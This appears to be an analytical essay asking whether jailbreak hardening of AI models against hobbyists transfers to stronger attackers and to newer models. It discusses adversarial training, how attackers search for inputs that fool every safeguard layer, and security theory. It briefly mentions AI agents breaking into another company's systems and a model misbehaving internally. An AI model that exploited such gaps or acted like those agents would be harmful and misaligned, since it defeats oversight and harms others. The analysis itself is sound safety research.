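# Does hardening AI models against today's attackers protect against more dangerous ones later?

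## The case for early deployment and the assumption it rests on

Companies that offer AI models to the public train them to refuse certain requests, such as for help making a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. Some users get around these refusals with a *jailbreak*, an input that gets a model to give help its developer meant to block. A jailbreak may work for only one question, but a *universal jailbreak* is a reusable technique that works on most harmful requests in a domain, which makes it useful for long projects that involve many questions.

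When developers learn of a jailbreak, they usually try to fix the weakness behind it. *Hardening* means changing a system in response to attacks so that they stop working, and it is one reason given for releasing models early. The argument is that hobbyists will attack an early model while it can do little damage, and the developer will fix the weaknesses they find. Years later, when models are dangerous and states or criminal groups want to misuse them, the improved defences will already be in place. This argument assumes that a defence that kept weak attackers out of a weak model will give some protection against strong attackers on a strong one.

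### Safeguards and attackers

A developer's *safeguards* are everything it puts between a user and harmful output. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company protects its model GPT-6 Astra against misuse for hacking, and the approach is fairly typical. OpenAI trains the model to refuse. It also runs *classifiers*, separate and usually smaller AI systems that screen inputs or outputs and block the harmful ones. (Some of its newer classifiers inspect the model's internal activity instead of its text.) Its slower measures include reviewing past use for signs of abuse, acting against the people it catches, and applying a stricter standard to accounts that look risky. OpenAI also limits who can use the most dangerous abilities. At first, only a small group of testers had access to Astra's advanced hacking skills.

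Defenses are stacked in layers so that an attack has to get through all of them. Suppose three layers each miss one attack in ten. If their misses are independent, one attack in a thousand gets through. If the same inputs fool all three, one in ten gets through, and the extra layers add nothing. An attacker with time can search for inputs that fool every layer.

Developers harden the model itself mainly by *adversarial training*, which means training it on attacks so that it learns to resist them. They collect attacks from users' conversations, from people they pay to attack the model ("red-teamers") or from programs that generate them. They pair each attack with the answer the model should have given, often a refusal. They then adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make that answer more probable and the harmful one less so. They also include harmless requests,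 because a model trained only on refusals would start refusing those too. Then they attack the new version, add the attacks that still work to the collection, and train the model again.

In symbols, if the collection holds attacks $a_1, \dots, a_n$, and $L(\theta, a_i)$ measures how far a model with weights $\theta$ is from the desired answer to attack $a_i$, training looks for weights that make

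$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(\theta, a_i)$$

small. No attack outside the collection appears in that sum. A model may still resist new attacks, because it has generalised from the old ones, much as it can answer questions it never met in training. How far it generalises is something researchers have to measure.

Attackers fall into roughly three levels. A *hobbyist* has little time or money, a *skilled* attacker is an expert with a modest budget, and a *well-resourced* attacker is a team with months to work and plenty of money, such as a state can assemble. Attacks also differ in whether they are tailored to the defence. A *static attack* uses an input chosen beforehand without regard to the defence, such as an old prompt copied from a forum. In an *adaptive attack*, the attacker designs or adjusts the input against the particular defence. Hobbyists can adapt too, but they tend to give up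 sooner.

### The argument as OpenAI makes it

OpenAI opened GPT-3, an early large language model, to outside developers and researchers in June 2020. In *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), OpenAI reported that deployment had taught it far more about misuse "than would have been possible through research alone".

The details support this, at least for one kind of learning. Before release, OpenAI had worried most about influence operations, which use a model to mass-produce political propaganda, and it had focused its rules and detection system on those and on malware. It then stopped hundreds of actors who were misusing GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including sending spam for dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies. The company had also capped the length of the model's outputs, because earlier propagandists had written long articles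 by hand. A pilot study showed that the caps had little effect on policy violations, and OpenAI came to suspect that short posts amplifying misleading content were the greater risk. It found that academic test sets poorly matched the misuse it was seeing, so it built its own classifiers and also used them to filter its models' training data.

A company could hardly have learned all this without deploying the model. But these discoveries are about what people wanted from the model, and the people in the examples are spammers and role-players. The account doesn't measure how hard it was to keep any of them out or describe what a determined expert could have done.

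OpenAI made the general argument most fully in its 2025 statement of principles, *How we think about safety and alignment*. The statement contrasts two views of progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do cognitive work about as well as people can. In a "discontinuous world", AGI arrives in one leap, so all anyone can do is practise for that moment, and it makes sense to treat today's weak systems with more caution than their abilities warrant. OpenAI said it held back GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, in 2019 because it thought this way at the time. It now believes in a "continuous world", where AGI is one point in a series of steadily more useful systems. In that world, it argues, the way to make the next system safe is to "learn from the current system", and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". Under this policy, called *iterative deployment*,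 a company releases a model, watches what happens and improves the safeguards before releasing the next.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, briefly made the case for early deployment on stage in April 2025 (The Singju Post, *Transcript of OpenAI's Sam Altman on the Future of AI*, 2025). When he pointed to the company's safety record, the interviewer, Chris Anderson, objected that a track record is not the issue when the technology's power is growing exponentially. Altman granted that the stakes rise, but answered that the way to learn to build safe systems is to deploy them and get feedback "while the stakes are relatively low".

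Applied to jailbreaks, the reasoning goes like this:

1. Models improve in steps small enough that each one resembles the next.
2. Users find weaknesses that a developer's own tests miss.
3. Early models can do little harm, so the weaknesses that users find in them cost little.
4. The developer repairs those weaknesses.
5. The repairs, or what the developer learned in making them, protect later models, whose failures would cost a great deal.

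Step 2 is well supported. Besides the experience with GPT-3, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model used only internally misbehaved in ways the company's existing tests had not captured. Steps 3 and 4 are plausible for the models of the early 2020s. The argument depends most on step 5, which OpenAI treats more cautiously than its slogans suggest. It wrote in the same 2025 statement that insights from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for future ones, which is compatible with almost any degree of usefulness.

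### Two kinds of transfer

*Transfer* here means that robustness gained against one attacker level, type of attack or model holds against another. Step 5 runs two cases together.

One kind of transfer is across attackers, where the same model faces a better-equipped opponent. A filter that has learned to catch prompts hobbyists share may or may not slow down an expert who studies it and writes new ones.

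The other is transfer across models, where the attackers stay the same but the developer replaces the model with a more capable one. The new model may follow instructions in forms that the old one could not read, or work for hours with tools where the old one answered a single question. The old defences have not been tested on these new abilities. More capable models might also be easier to defend, if they are better at recognising what a user is trying to do.

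A model's usefulness to attackers and the capability of the attackers it draws could change independently, but in practice they change together, which makes experience hard to interpret. A well-resourced team has little reason to spend months breaking into a model that can't help it much. The low stakes that make early release tolerable therefore keep the most dangerous attackers away, and the developer learns only from less dangerous ones. Years without a serious breach may mean that the defences are strong, or equally that no highly capable attacker has tried to break them.

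### What might carry over

"Learning from the current system" can refer to things that travel with very different ease.

A trained model's robustness is stored in its weights, so a developer that trains a new model from scratch has to train the resistance in again and check that the training worked. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested versions of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra for eighteen days before its release in November 2026. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early version with the biological classifiers switched off rarely refused requests from a benchmark on evading screening, although comparable versions of earlier models, including GPT-6 Astra, had refused. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request. Versions with the full production safeguards refused throughout, so the problem would not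 have affected users of the released model. This evidence comes from one benchmark and one unfinished model, but the older model's trained refusals did not automatically carry over to a newer model in the same family.

Known attacks are far easier to carry over to new models, because they can be kept in a file. A developer can run every old jailbreak against each new model, which software engineers call regression testing. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the company did this with jailbreaks from earlier testing periods. Developers can also use the file for adversarial training. This gives solid protection against anyone who reuses an old attack, which probably includes a lot of hobbyists. Protection against attacks that are not in the file again depends on how well the defences generalise.

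The defending team also gains skills and procedures, such as how to read the logs, whom to call and how to retrain a classifier overnight. OpenAI runs a round-the-clock rapid-response programme for new jailbreaks. Such skills don't depend on the details of any one model or attack. In the SecureBio episode, the procedure of letting outsiders test and then fixing what they found made up for the missing refusals. But a team can respond to an attack only after seeing it. That works well against people who post their jailbreaks online or use them conspicuously for months. A state that finds a jailbreak, keeps it secret and needs it for a single project may finish before the team begins to respond.

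A defender of early deployment can reasonably argue that organisations get better at defence, instead of that trained models stay robust. This claim is easier to believe, but it is also weaker. A practised team shortens the time for which a jailbreak works, but that doesn't mean it can stop a strong attacker from finding one.

### Objections to early deployment

Some of the early criticism came from Miles Brundage, once OpenAI's head of policy research and the first-named author of the company's 2022 account. In March 2025 he accused OpenAI of rewriting the history of GPT-2. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, quotes him as saying that the GPT-2 release was already iterative deployment, with OpenAI releasing the model in increments and sharing lessons at each step, and that nobody's caution rested on a belief in sudden leaps.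 Brundage worried that OpenAI's new version of the history put the burden of proof on people with concerns, who would look alarmist unless they had "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers". He called that a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI.

GPT-2 turned out to be harmless, but that doesn't mean its successors will be. If developers take its harmlessness as a reason to release those successors with less care, they will have learned the wrong lesson from early deployment.

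OpenAI can reply that it has since acted on much less than overwhelming evidence. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced in August that OpenAI could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached "Critical", a level in its safety framework for models that can attack well-defended systems largely on their own. On that basis, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. But the announcement followed an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, so it is hard to know how much of the caution came from principle and how much was a reaction to the break-in.

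Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, questioned step 1. He told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and each changes little, and that some of OpenAI's systems could differ a great deal from earlier ones. The blogger thezvi made the same objection more forcefully in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, arguing that progress can look smooth on a graph and still contain "phase changes" between models, after which existing precautions stop working or no longer match the threat. The blogger expected precautions to fail just as the harm they were holding back jumped, because growing capability causes both. Even so, the blogger supported iterative deployment for the models of the time, provided developers used it partly to find out when to stop.

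Releasing a new ability in stages only partly answers Trager, because it makes each release smaller but not the jump in ability between models. OpenAI can give an ability to a few trusted users before it gives it to everyone, as it did with Astra's hacking skills, and the 2025 statement foresaw such restrictions. But the jump to Astra supports Trager. OpenAI had rated Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, "High", and Astra reached the next level, "Critical", in a single generation. Anything OpenAI had learned from attacks on Sol was therefore about a less capable model.

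The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) fundamentally rejects the policy. OpenAI presents iterative deployment as a way of "embracing uncertainty", but MIRI's *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”* (2025) argues from the same uncertainty that if there is a decent chance superintelligence would kill everyone, its builders should wait until they know how to avoid that. MIRI is more concerned with the goals of AI systems than with jailbreaks, but its argument also applies to misuse, since learning from failures works only while the failures are survivable. OpenAI answers that theory alone will not reveal all the problems, so a developer who waits also goes without evidence. By late 2026, though, the company had moved some way towards its critics. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Altman and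 his colleague Greg Brockman wanted AI companies to agree on limits to how smart superintelligence gets and to have safeguards in place before each step up. This came hours after Anthropic, a rival developer, had said it was holding off the release of its next model, according to *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026).

In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, criticises safety policies that concentrate on testing a model just before its public release. By then someone may have stolen the model's weights, employees may have misused it, or the model may have pursued its own goals inside the company. Theft matters most for the hardening argument, because public attacks on a deployed chatbot do not test the defences that would stop it. A state that steals the weights does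 not have to get past the developer's classifiers, monitoring and account bans, which remain with the developer. Only the trained refusals come with the weights, and a thief can try to train those away.

METR grants that testing before release prevents many harms, including misuse by outsiders who reach the model through the developer's own service. Its objection limits the scope of the early-deployment argument but does not refute the part about jailbreaks. OpenAI can also reply that it can iterate inside the company. It says it responded to an internal model's misbehavior in 2026 by pausing access, turning the failures into new tests, adding monitoring and then restoring limited use. However, OpenAI now agrees with METR on the facts. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) states that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the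 models become more capable, and reports that the company paused part of its training for two weeks while it secured its research systems.

### What would count as transfer

None of these objections settles whether step 5 is true. Settling it requires an observation that would differ depending on whether defences transfer. The best candidate is the *cost to break*, the time or money an attacker needs to find a working jailbreak.

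Write $C(a, m, D)$ for the cost to attacker $a$ of breaking model $m$ behind defences $D$. Let $D_0$ be the defences before hobbyists attacked and $D_1$ the defences after the developer had responded to them. That hobbyists now find the system harder to break is no evidence of transfer, since they are the people the developer was responding to. Transfer across attackers means that for a stronger attacker $s$,

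$$C(s, m, D_1) > C(s, m, D_0).$$

Transfer across models means that the same inequality holds when a more capable model $m'$ replaces $m$. That is, the new model takes more effort to break with the inherited defences than without them. The size of the gap matters as much as its sign. If hardening multiplies the effort a hobbyist needs by a hundred but the effort an expert needs by only 1.1, the protection does transfer to the expert, but the transfer is nearly worthless.

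Developers more often publish an *attack success rate*, the share of attack attempts, or of harmful requests, on which an attack works. The figures for Astra show how far the two measures can diverge. On its own set of hacking-related jailbreak tests, OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%, so the share that got past the model's refusals fell from 41% to 8.5%. If every try were an independent draw with those odds, an attacker would need about 2.4 tries on average against Sol and about 12 against Astra. The extra tries are a real gain because they give the monitoring system more chances to detect the attack, but they are not much of an obstacle to anyone who can script them. An adaptive attacker's tries are also not independent draws from OpenAI's test set, so the actual number needed could be far higher or far lower.

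The comparison also doesn't show what caused the improvement. OpenAI credits new training techniques. Years of public jailbreaks may have helped the company develop them, or it might have found them anyway. Showing that early deployment helped would require comparing the new model with a version developed without the benefit of those attacks, and no company builds such a version of its flagship model. Researchers can make a similar comparison on a small scale by hardening a system against some attacks and testing it with others they have held back.

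Even a large rise in the cost of an attack may not be enough. An attacker gives up when breaking the model costs more than its help is worth, and that help is worth more with each generation of models. A defence that raises the cost of a jailbreak from a thousand dollars to a hundred thousand works very well against hobbyists and most criminals, but a state that wants the model's capabilities may readily pay that much.

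## What theory says about learning from weak attackers

Much of the theory about weak and strong attackers comes from work on image classifiers, which an attacker can fool by altering a picture slightly. Its central quantity is *robust risk*, the expected loss when the attacker makes the worst change open to them. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, define it like this. Let $N(x)$ be the set of inputs into which an attacker can turn an original input $x$, let $y$ be the correct response, and let $\ell$ measure the loss when a model $f$ responds differently. Then

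$$L_N(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x'\in N(x)}\ell(f(x'),y)\right].$$

For a chatbot, $x$ could be a plainly worded harmful request, $N(x)$ all the disguises the attacker can give it, and $y$ a refusal. If the loss is 1 when the model helps and 0 when it refuses, robust risk is the share of harmful requests for which at least one disguise works. This is a much stricter standard than the average loss over collected attacks, which adversarial training minimizes. A model that resists 999 out of 1,000 disguises of a request has an average loss of 0.001 on that request but a worst-case loss of 1.

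### Attacks inside a larger set of attacks

Let $S(x)$ be the inputs a hobbyist can produce and $T(x)$ the inputs an expert can produce. An expert can copy anything a hobbyist does, so $S(x)$ lies inside $T(x)$. The maximum over a larger set is at least as big, so

$$L_S(f)\le L_T(f).$$

That gives a lower bound on the expert's success but no upper bound. For example, suppose a filter has a complete list of the hobbyist's inputs and blocks exactly those. The hobbyist never succeeds, so $L_S=0$. If the expert can find, for every request, a working disguise that isn't on the list, then $L_T=1$, the worst possible value. If $\ell$ measures harm instead of counting successes, $L_T$ can be as large as the harm the model can do.

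The inequality is more useful in reverse. A defence that holds against everything in $T$ must also hold against everything in $S$, so hardening a model against experts protects it from hobbyists. This gives developers a reason to hire experts to attack a model, which they can do without releasing it.

A stronger attacker may also search better within the same set. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) compares a model's true robust risk with the risk measured using one particular attack method. It calls the difference the model's "obscurity to an adversary", meaning that harmful inputs exist but the method fails to find them. The measured risk can therefore be too low but never too high. One image defence classified 75% of attacked pictures correctly under the kind of attack its inventors had used, and none under a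 better search. Failed attacks by hobbyists can likewise make a model look more robust than it is.

So hardening a model against hobbyists protects it against experts only if some further condition holds. Both attackers might find the same holes, or a fix might remove a cause that many holes share, including holes no hobbyist has found.

Dai and colleagues work out a version of the shared-cause condition. They split a model into a part that turns the input into a list of numbers, its *features*, and a part that makes a decision from those features. They then measure *variation*, the largest distance between the features of any two inputs the attacker is permitted to make from the same original, averaged over originals. They prove that $L_T-L_S$ is at most a constant times the variation over $T$, so if nothing in the expert's set moves the features much, the expert can't do much more than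 the hobbyist.

The developer can measure variation only over $S$, so the proof needs a guarantee that low variation over $S$ implies low variation over $T$. Dai and colleagues show that this holds for certain linear models but leave open whether it holds for neural networks. The guarantee fails completely if the weak attacker can't change the input at all, because every model then has zero variation over $S$, whatever a strong attacker could do to it.

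In their experiments, robustness to one attack transferred unevenly to others. They trained an image classifier to resist small changes to pixels, and it classified 66.7% of images correctly under that attack. Accuracy was almost the same, 66.5%, when the attacker could also recolour the image. It fell to 34.7% when the pixel changes could be twice as large, and to 0.8% when the attacker could also bend the image slightly. They then trained a second classifier on the same weak attack, with an extra penalty for variation. It scored 34.4% against the attacker who could bend images, although it had never trained on bent images. Its accuracy on unaltered images was about three percentage points lower than the first classifier's.

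So a developer can encourage transfer. But the two classifiers scored almost the same against the weak attack, 66.7% and 67.4%, so testing them only with that attack would have missed the difference. For language models, there is at least one encouraging theorem about training with short attacks to resist longer ones, though it applies to a simplified setting.

### A worked example with overlapping holes

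Suppose a system has 100 holes. Hobbyists find and close each of 90 "easy" ones at a rate of 0.1 a month, and an expert finds each of those at a rate of 1 a month. Hobbyists never find the other 10, the "hard" ones, which an expert finds at a rate of 0.05 a month each. After $t$ months of hobbyist attacks, the average number of easy holes still open is $90e^{-0.1t}$. An expert who arrives then finds holes at a monthly rate of

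$$90e^{-0.1t}\times 1+10\times 0.05.$$

The expert's mean wait for a first hole is the 720 hours in a month divided by this rate. The hobbyists' mean wait is calculated the same way, but with only the easy holes, at a rate of 0.1 a month each.

| Months of hobbyist attacks | Easy holes open, on average | Hobbyists' wait for a hole | Expert's wait for a hole |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 80 hours | 8 hours |
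| 24 | 8.2 | 880 hours | 83 hours |
| 60 | 0.2 | 32,000 hours | 1,000 hours |
| No limit | 0 | No limit | 1,440 hours |

These figures assume the number of open holes equals its average, but the actual number can differ. After 60 months, there is about an 80% chance that hobbyists have closed every easy hole, and then the expert already waits 1,440 hours. If one easy hole is left, the expert waits 480 hours.

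Hardening transfers very well here, since five years of hobbyist attacks make the expert's job about 125 times as long. But the 10 hard holes, which made up less than 1% of the expert's finds at the start, limit this gain, and no amount of further hobbyist effort can raise that limit. The developer sees only the hobbyists' column, which keeps improving after the expert's column has almost stopped. And 1,440 hours isn't long for a state, because ten experts searching independently would need only about six days.

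Without the hard holes, both attackers would be looking for the same holes, and the expert would always need a tenth of the hobbyists' time. The wait would then reach 3,200 hours after five years and keep growing. If half of the hard holes shared a cause with easy ones, so that repairing the easy ones closed them too, the limit would double to 2,880 hours. Some overlap is realistic, since separate searchers sometimes find the same flaw in ordinary software.

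Overlap also depends on how hard people search. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) summarises an argument by Garfinkel and Dafoe that a defender who invests little has probably missed the hole an attacker finds, while one who invests enough can plausibly find every hole. A million hobbyists are a large investment, but in the example they search only for the easy holes.

Suppose the developer replaces the model after five years, and the new one reopens 45 of the easy holes. The expert's wait falls from 1,000 hours to about 16, only twice what it was before any hardening. Rerunning the old attacks before release could catch those 45 holes, but not any new ones.

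### How long finding and fixing takes

The exponential decay in the example comes from reliability growth theory, which engineers use to predict how software improves with testing. Anderson applies the theory to security in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*. If bug $i$ has a chance $e^{-E_i t}$ of surviving $t$ random tests, and a large system has bugs of every difficulty, the failure rate after long testing is roughly $K/t$, where $K$ depends on the initial quality of the code. Testing removes the easy bugs first and leaves harder ones, so doubling the time between failures takes about twice as much total testing. In this model there is no fixed limit like the 1,440 hours, but progress is slow. An expert who finds every bug ten times as fast as the testers will break the system in a tenth of the time that the testers' experience suggests.

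Anderson's result assumes that bugs are independent, that testers find them at random and that someone fixes them at once. In one of his examples where these assumptions fail, banks had used special processors to protect cash-machine PINs for about 20 years, and the processors had attracted little outside attention. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective. The holes were related, so learning about one helped people find the next. Shared causes can therefore help attackers as well as defenders, depending on who understands them first.

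The attackers can also change suddenly. When Sky TV encrypted the channel that carried *Star Trek* in the early 1990s, students in Germany lost legal access to it and worked hard to break the encryption. Anderson also expects newly added code to cause most of a growing system's failures, much as a new AI model can reopen holes that were fixed in an earlier one.

Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, state exactly when finding and fixing is enough for an AI system. Each open hole must have at least some minimum chance $\epsilon$ of discovery in every round, each repair must work, and later updates must not undo it. For a system with $N$ possible attacks, the chance that any is still open after $t$ rounds is then at most

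$$N(1-\epsilon)^t,$$

which shrinks to zero. For the 90 easy holes in the example, this gives at most a 22% chance that one is still open after 60 months, and it takes about 91 months to bring the figure below 1%. The hard holes break the discovery condition, because hobbyists have no chance of finding them. The new model breaks the condition on updates.

Majumdar and Chavan also consider systems that keep gaining abilities. For example, a model that accepts longer inputs is open to attacks that would not have fit within the old limit. If every attack stays discoverable from the moment it becomes possible, the defender will eventually block each one. But new attacks may keep becoming possible, so the defender may never have all of them blocked at the same time, and an attacker needs only one that isn't blocked yet.

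### Reacting to attacks as a strategy

The usual advice in computer security is to find weaknesses before attackers do. In *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security*, Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues (2009) found that, under certain conditions, a defender who only reacts to attacks does hardly any worse than one who follows this advice. Of the theoretical results, this one most supports the case for early deployment.

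They model a system as a graph. Each point is a state, such as "the attacker controls the web server", and each edge is a step from one state to another. The attacker picks a path and collects a reward for every state along it. The defender has a budget $B$ and puts an amount $d(e)$ on each edge $e$. Some edges are harder to defend than others, and the edge's *attack surface* $w(e)$ measures how hard. An attack $a$ costs the attacker

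$$\text{cost}(a,d)=\sum_{e\in a}\frac{d(e)}{w(e)}.$$

The attacker's profit is the rewards minus this cost. Defences in the model raise the cost of an attack but never block it. The defender hopes the attacker will then choose a better option.

The two sides play many rounds. In each, the defender divides up the budget, the attacker sees the division and chooses any path, and the defender then learns which edges the attacker used. The defender doesn't know about edges the attacker hasn't used yet, and never learns the rewards. Barth and colleagues propose a simple rule: after every attack, the defender shifts budget towards the edges just used, but still counts all the earlier attacks to avoid overreacting to the latest one.

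They then compare this defender with a rival who knew the whole graph and all the rewards from the start, but had to choose one division of the budget and keep it. After $T$ attacks on a graph with $|E|$ edges, the attacker's average profit against the reactive defender exceeds the average against any such fixed plan by at most

$$B\sqrt{\frac{\log|E|}{2T}}+\frac{B\left(\log|E|+\overline{w^{-1}}\right)}{T},$$

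where $\overline{w^{-1}}$ is the average of $1/w(e)$. With 100 edges that all have an attack surface of 1, the gap is at most 21% of the budget after 100 attacks and 1.6% after 10,000. A second theorem gives a similar result for the attacker's total rewards divided by total costs.

Reacting to attacks can even work better than planning for them. Suppose many targets look alike and only one is worth anything to attackers. A defender who plans ahead without knowing which one it is has to spread the budget evenly, while a reactive defender can see where the attacks go and spend it there. OpenAI prepared for people to use GPT-3 for propaganda but encountered spammers, which fits this pattern well.

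The theorems hold for any sequence of attacks, including one that starts with hobbyists and ends with a state, and they don't require the attackers to be rational. But the defender has to see every attack, and someone can keep a jailbreak secret. The defender must also be able to move the budget around without penalty. Retraining a classifier comes fairly close to that, but rebuilding a model doesn't. The theorems also require that no single attack be catastrophic.

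### When one late loss outweighs the rest

The attacker's rewards don't appear in the bound. The comparison holds the sequence of attacks fixed, so the attacker collects the same rewards against both defenders, and the rewards cancel, leaving only the costs.

An example shows what this leaves out. Suppose a system has two edges, each with an attack surface of 1, and the defender has a budget of 10. Hobbyists attack one edge 999 times for a reward of 1 each time, and then an expert attacks the other edge once for a reward of a million. The reactive defender starts with nothing on either edge and puts the whole budget on the hobbyists' edge after the first attack, so the hobbyists pay 9,980 in total and the expert pays nothing. A planner who split the budget evenly would have made the attackers pay only 5,000 in total, so the reactive defender did nearly twice as well by the theorem's measure.

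The best fixed plan by that measure also puts all 10 on the hobbyists' edge, and costs the attackers 9,990. The reactive defender rivals the best plan, but neither has prepared for the only attack that mattered. The comparison also assumes that the same attacks happen whatever the defender does, so it doesn't count attacks that a better defence would have deterred.

Barth and colleagues acknowledge this limit, writing that reactive approaches are "ill-suited for defending against catastrophic attacks", because the defender gets no later round in which to apply what it learned. Early deployment is supposed to prepare for such attacks, but the theorem gives no reason to think that lessons from early, low-damage rounds will carry over to them.

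The same problem affects learning theory more widely. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that most algorithms with guarantees of this kind work by trying everything, which is fine only if every mistake is recoverable. The guarantees concern *regret*, the gap between the learner's results and those of a good benchmark. Typically, the average regret per round is guaranteed to approach zero. A learner can meet that standard and still make any number of serious mistakes, as long as they become rare enough.

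Plaut and colleagues therefore multiply where others add. If $\mu_t$ is the chance of getting through round $t$ without a catastrophe, the chance of getting through all $T$ rounds is

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t.$$

Even an average risk of 0.1% a round leaves about one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 rounds. For the total risk to stay small, the risk per round must fall faster than the number of rounds grows.

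In general, a learner that rarely asks a mentor for help is provably almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor could have avoided it every time. But the learner's total regret and its rate of asking for help can both approach zero if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn and what is safe in one situation is usually safe in similar ones. In a follow-up, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), the learner's basic rule is to act alone in familiar situations and ask for help in unfamiliar ones.

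These results are about an agent choosing actions, so they apply to jailbreaks only by analogy. The closest equivalent of a mentor is probably an expert who can show the developer how an attack would work before it harms anyone. Hobbyists can do this for the attacks they can find. For other attacks, the developer needs either better experts or a good reason to think those attacks resemble the ones already seen.

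### When waiting to be attacked is rational

Even a defender who could prepare for every threat might not want to pay for it. Böhme and Moore (2010) explain why in *The Iterated Weakest Link*, a short account of a model they had presented the year before. In the model, a defender protects an asset against 25 possible threats, each with its own countermeasure. The defender knows what the countermeasures cost, but only roughly what each attack would cost the attacker. The attacker knows the attack costs exactly, and in each round uses the cheapest attack that isn't yet blocked, provided it is profitable. The defender can then block that attack before the next round.

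Böhme and Moore compare a defender who must buy all their protection at the start with one who can add more after each attack. They vary $\sigma$, the defender's uncertainty about the cost of attacks.

| Uncertainty $\sigma$ | Defences bought, one chance only | Rounds with an attack | Defences bought at the start, more allowed later | Rounds with an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 0% | 11 | 0% |
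| 1 | 12 | 2.4% | 9 | 6.1% |
| 4 | 0 | 100% | 7 | 15.7% |
| 8 | 0 | 100% | 3 | 32.7% |

With no uncertainty, waiting has no value, because the defender already knows which weaknesses to fix. With a little uncertainty, the defender who can react buys fewer defences at the start and suffers more attacks than the defender with one chance, but wastes less money and gets a return on security spending of 52.8%, against 31.2%. With a lot of uncertainty, the defender with one chance buys nothing, since any particular defence would probably be in the wrong place. The defender who can react still buys a few, then uses the attacks to learn where else defences are needed. A developer that knows little about how people will misuse its AI model is in much the same position, so these results give some support to early deployment.

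However, the model has only one kind of attacker, so the hole that an attack reveals is the easiest one for everybody to exploit, and closing it makes attacking harder for whoever comes next. If hobbyists and experts find different attacks easy, fixing the holes that hobbyists reveal may leave open the ones that are easiest for experts. Böhme and Moore's own example is card fraud in Britain, where banks replaced signatures with PINs. Fraud in shops fell, as the banks had expected. Fraudsters moved to foreign cash machines and to purchases made without the card faster than the banks had foreseen, though the banks could at least see this happening and respond.

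The defender in Böhme and Moore's model can also afford successful attacks. In their numerical example, the asset is worth $1 million and earns 5%, while a successful attack costs $25,000, or 2.5% of the asset's value. The defender can lose every round and still make a profit, which is why doing nothing can be the best choice. Böhme and Moore do consider one kind of irreversibility, which is spending that can't be recovered. If countermeasures need a large investment of this kind, a moderately uncertain defender who can react later buys more protection at the start than it otherwise would.

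Irreversible *losses* change the answer much more. Suppose a defence costs $1,000 and there is a 10% chance that attackers will use the hole it closes. A defender who waits has a 10% chance of paying for both the loss and the defence, so waiting is cheaper on average only if the loss is below $9,000. If the loss is $1 million, waiting is cheaper only when the chance of attack is below about 0.1%. Uncertainty then becomes a reason to buy the defence now, because a defender who can't be confident that the chance is that low should buy it even though it will probably turn out to be unnecessary.

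A defender can also reduce the uncertainty without waiting for an attack. *The Days Before Zero Day* (2016) extends Böhme and Moore's model to security work done before release, through which the defender learns more about the system's weaknesses and makes attacks more expensive. For an AI developer, that would include paying experts to attack a model while it is still private. How much hobbyists could add by attacking the released model depends on how much their discoveries overlap with the experts', which can't be determined from any of these theoretical models.

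## Experiments on image classifiers and Go programs

Researchers first ran controlled experiments on this question with image classifiers, because they could define the attackers exactly. An attacker may usually change each pixel's brightness by at most a limit $\varepsilon$, often 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, a change people barely notice. The attack succeeds if the classifier then names the wrong object. A weak attacker and a strong one can have the same limit and differ only in how well they search for changes that fool the classifier.

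### One step or many

The cheap attack is the fast gradient sign method. The attacker computes the gradient, which gives the effect of a tiny change in each pixel on the classifier's loss $L$, and moves every pixel by the full $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss:

$$x' = x+\varepsilon\cdot\text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L\right).$$

This single step works well if the loss rises in a roughly straight line. The stronger attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes many small steps. It recomputes the gradient after each one, so it can follow the loss when it curves, and pulls back any pixel that has passed the limit.

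In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained some networks on the one-step attack and others on PGD. When $\varepsilon$ was large, networks trained on the one-step attack had no robustness to PGD. When it was small, the two attacks produced much the same images, so the one-step attack was a reasonable substitute for PGD. On CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, a network trained on seven-step PGD classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD. Training on the stronger attack therefore also protected against the weaker one, and most of the gain remained when the attack took more steps than in training.

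Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times on individual images and kept reaching about the same loss. They conjectured that a network that resists PGD will resist any attack that relies on gradients. PGD training still protected networks three years later, when stronger attacks had defeated many other defences.

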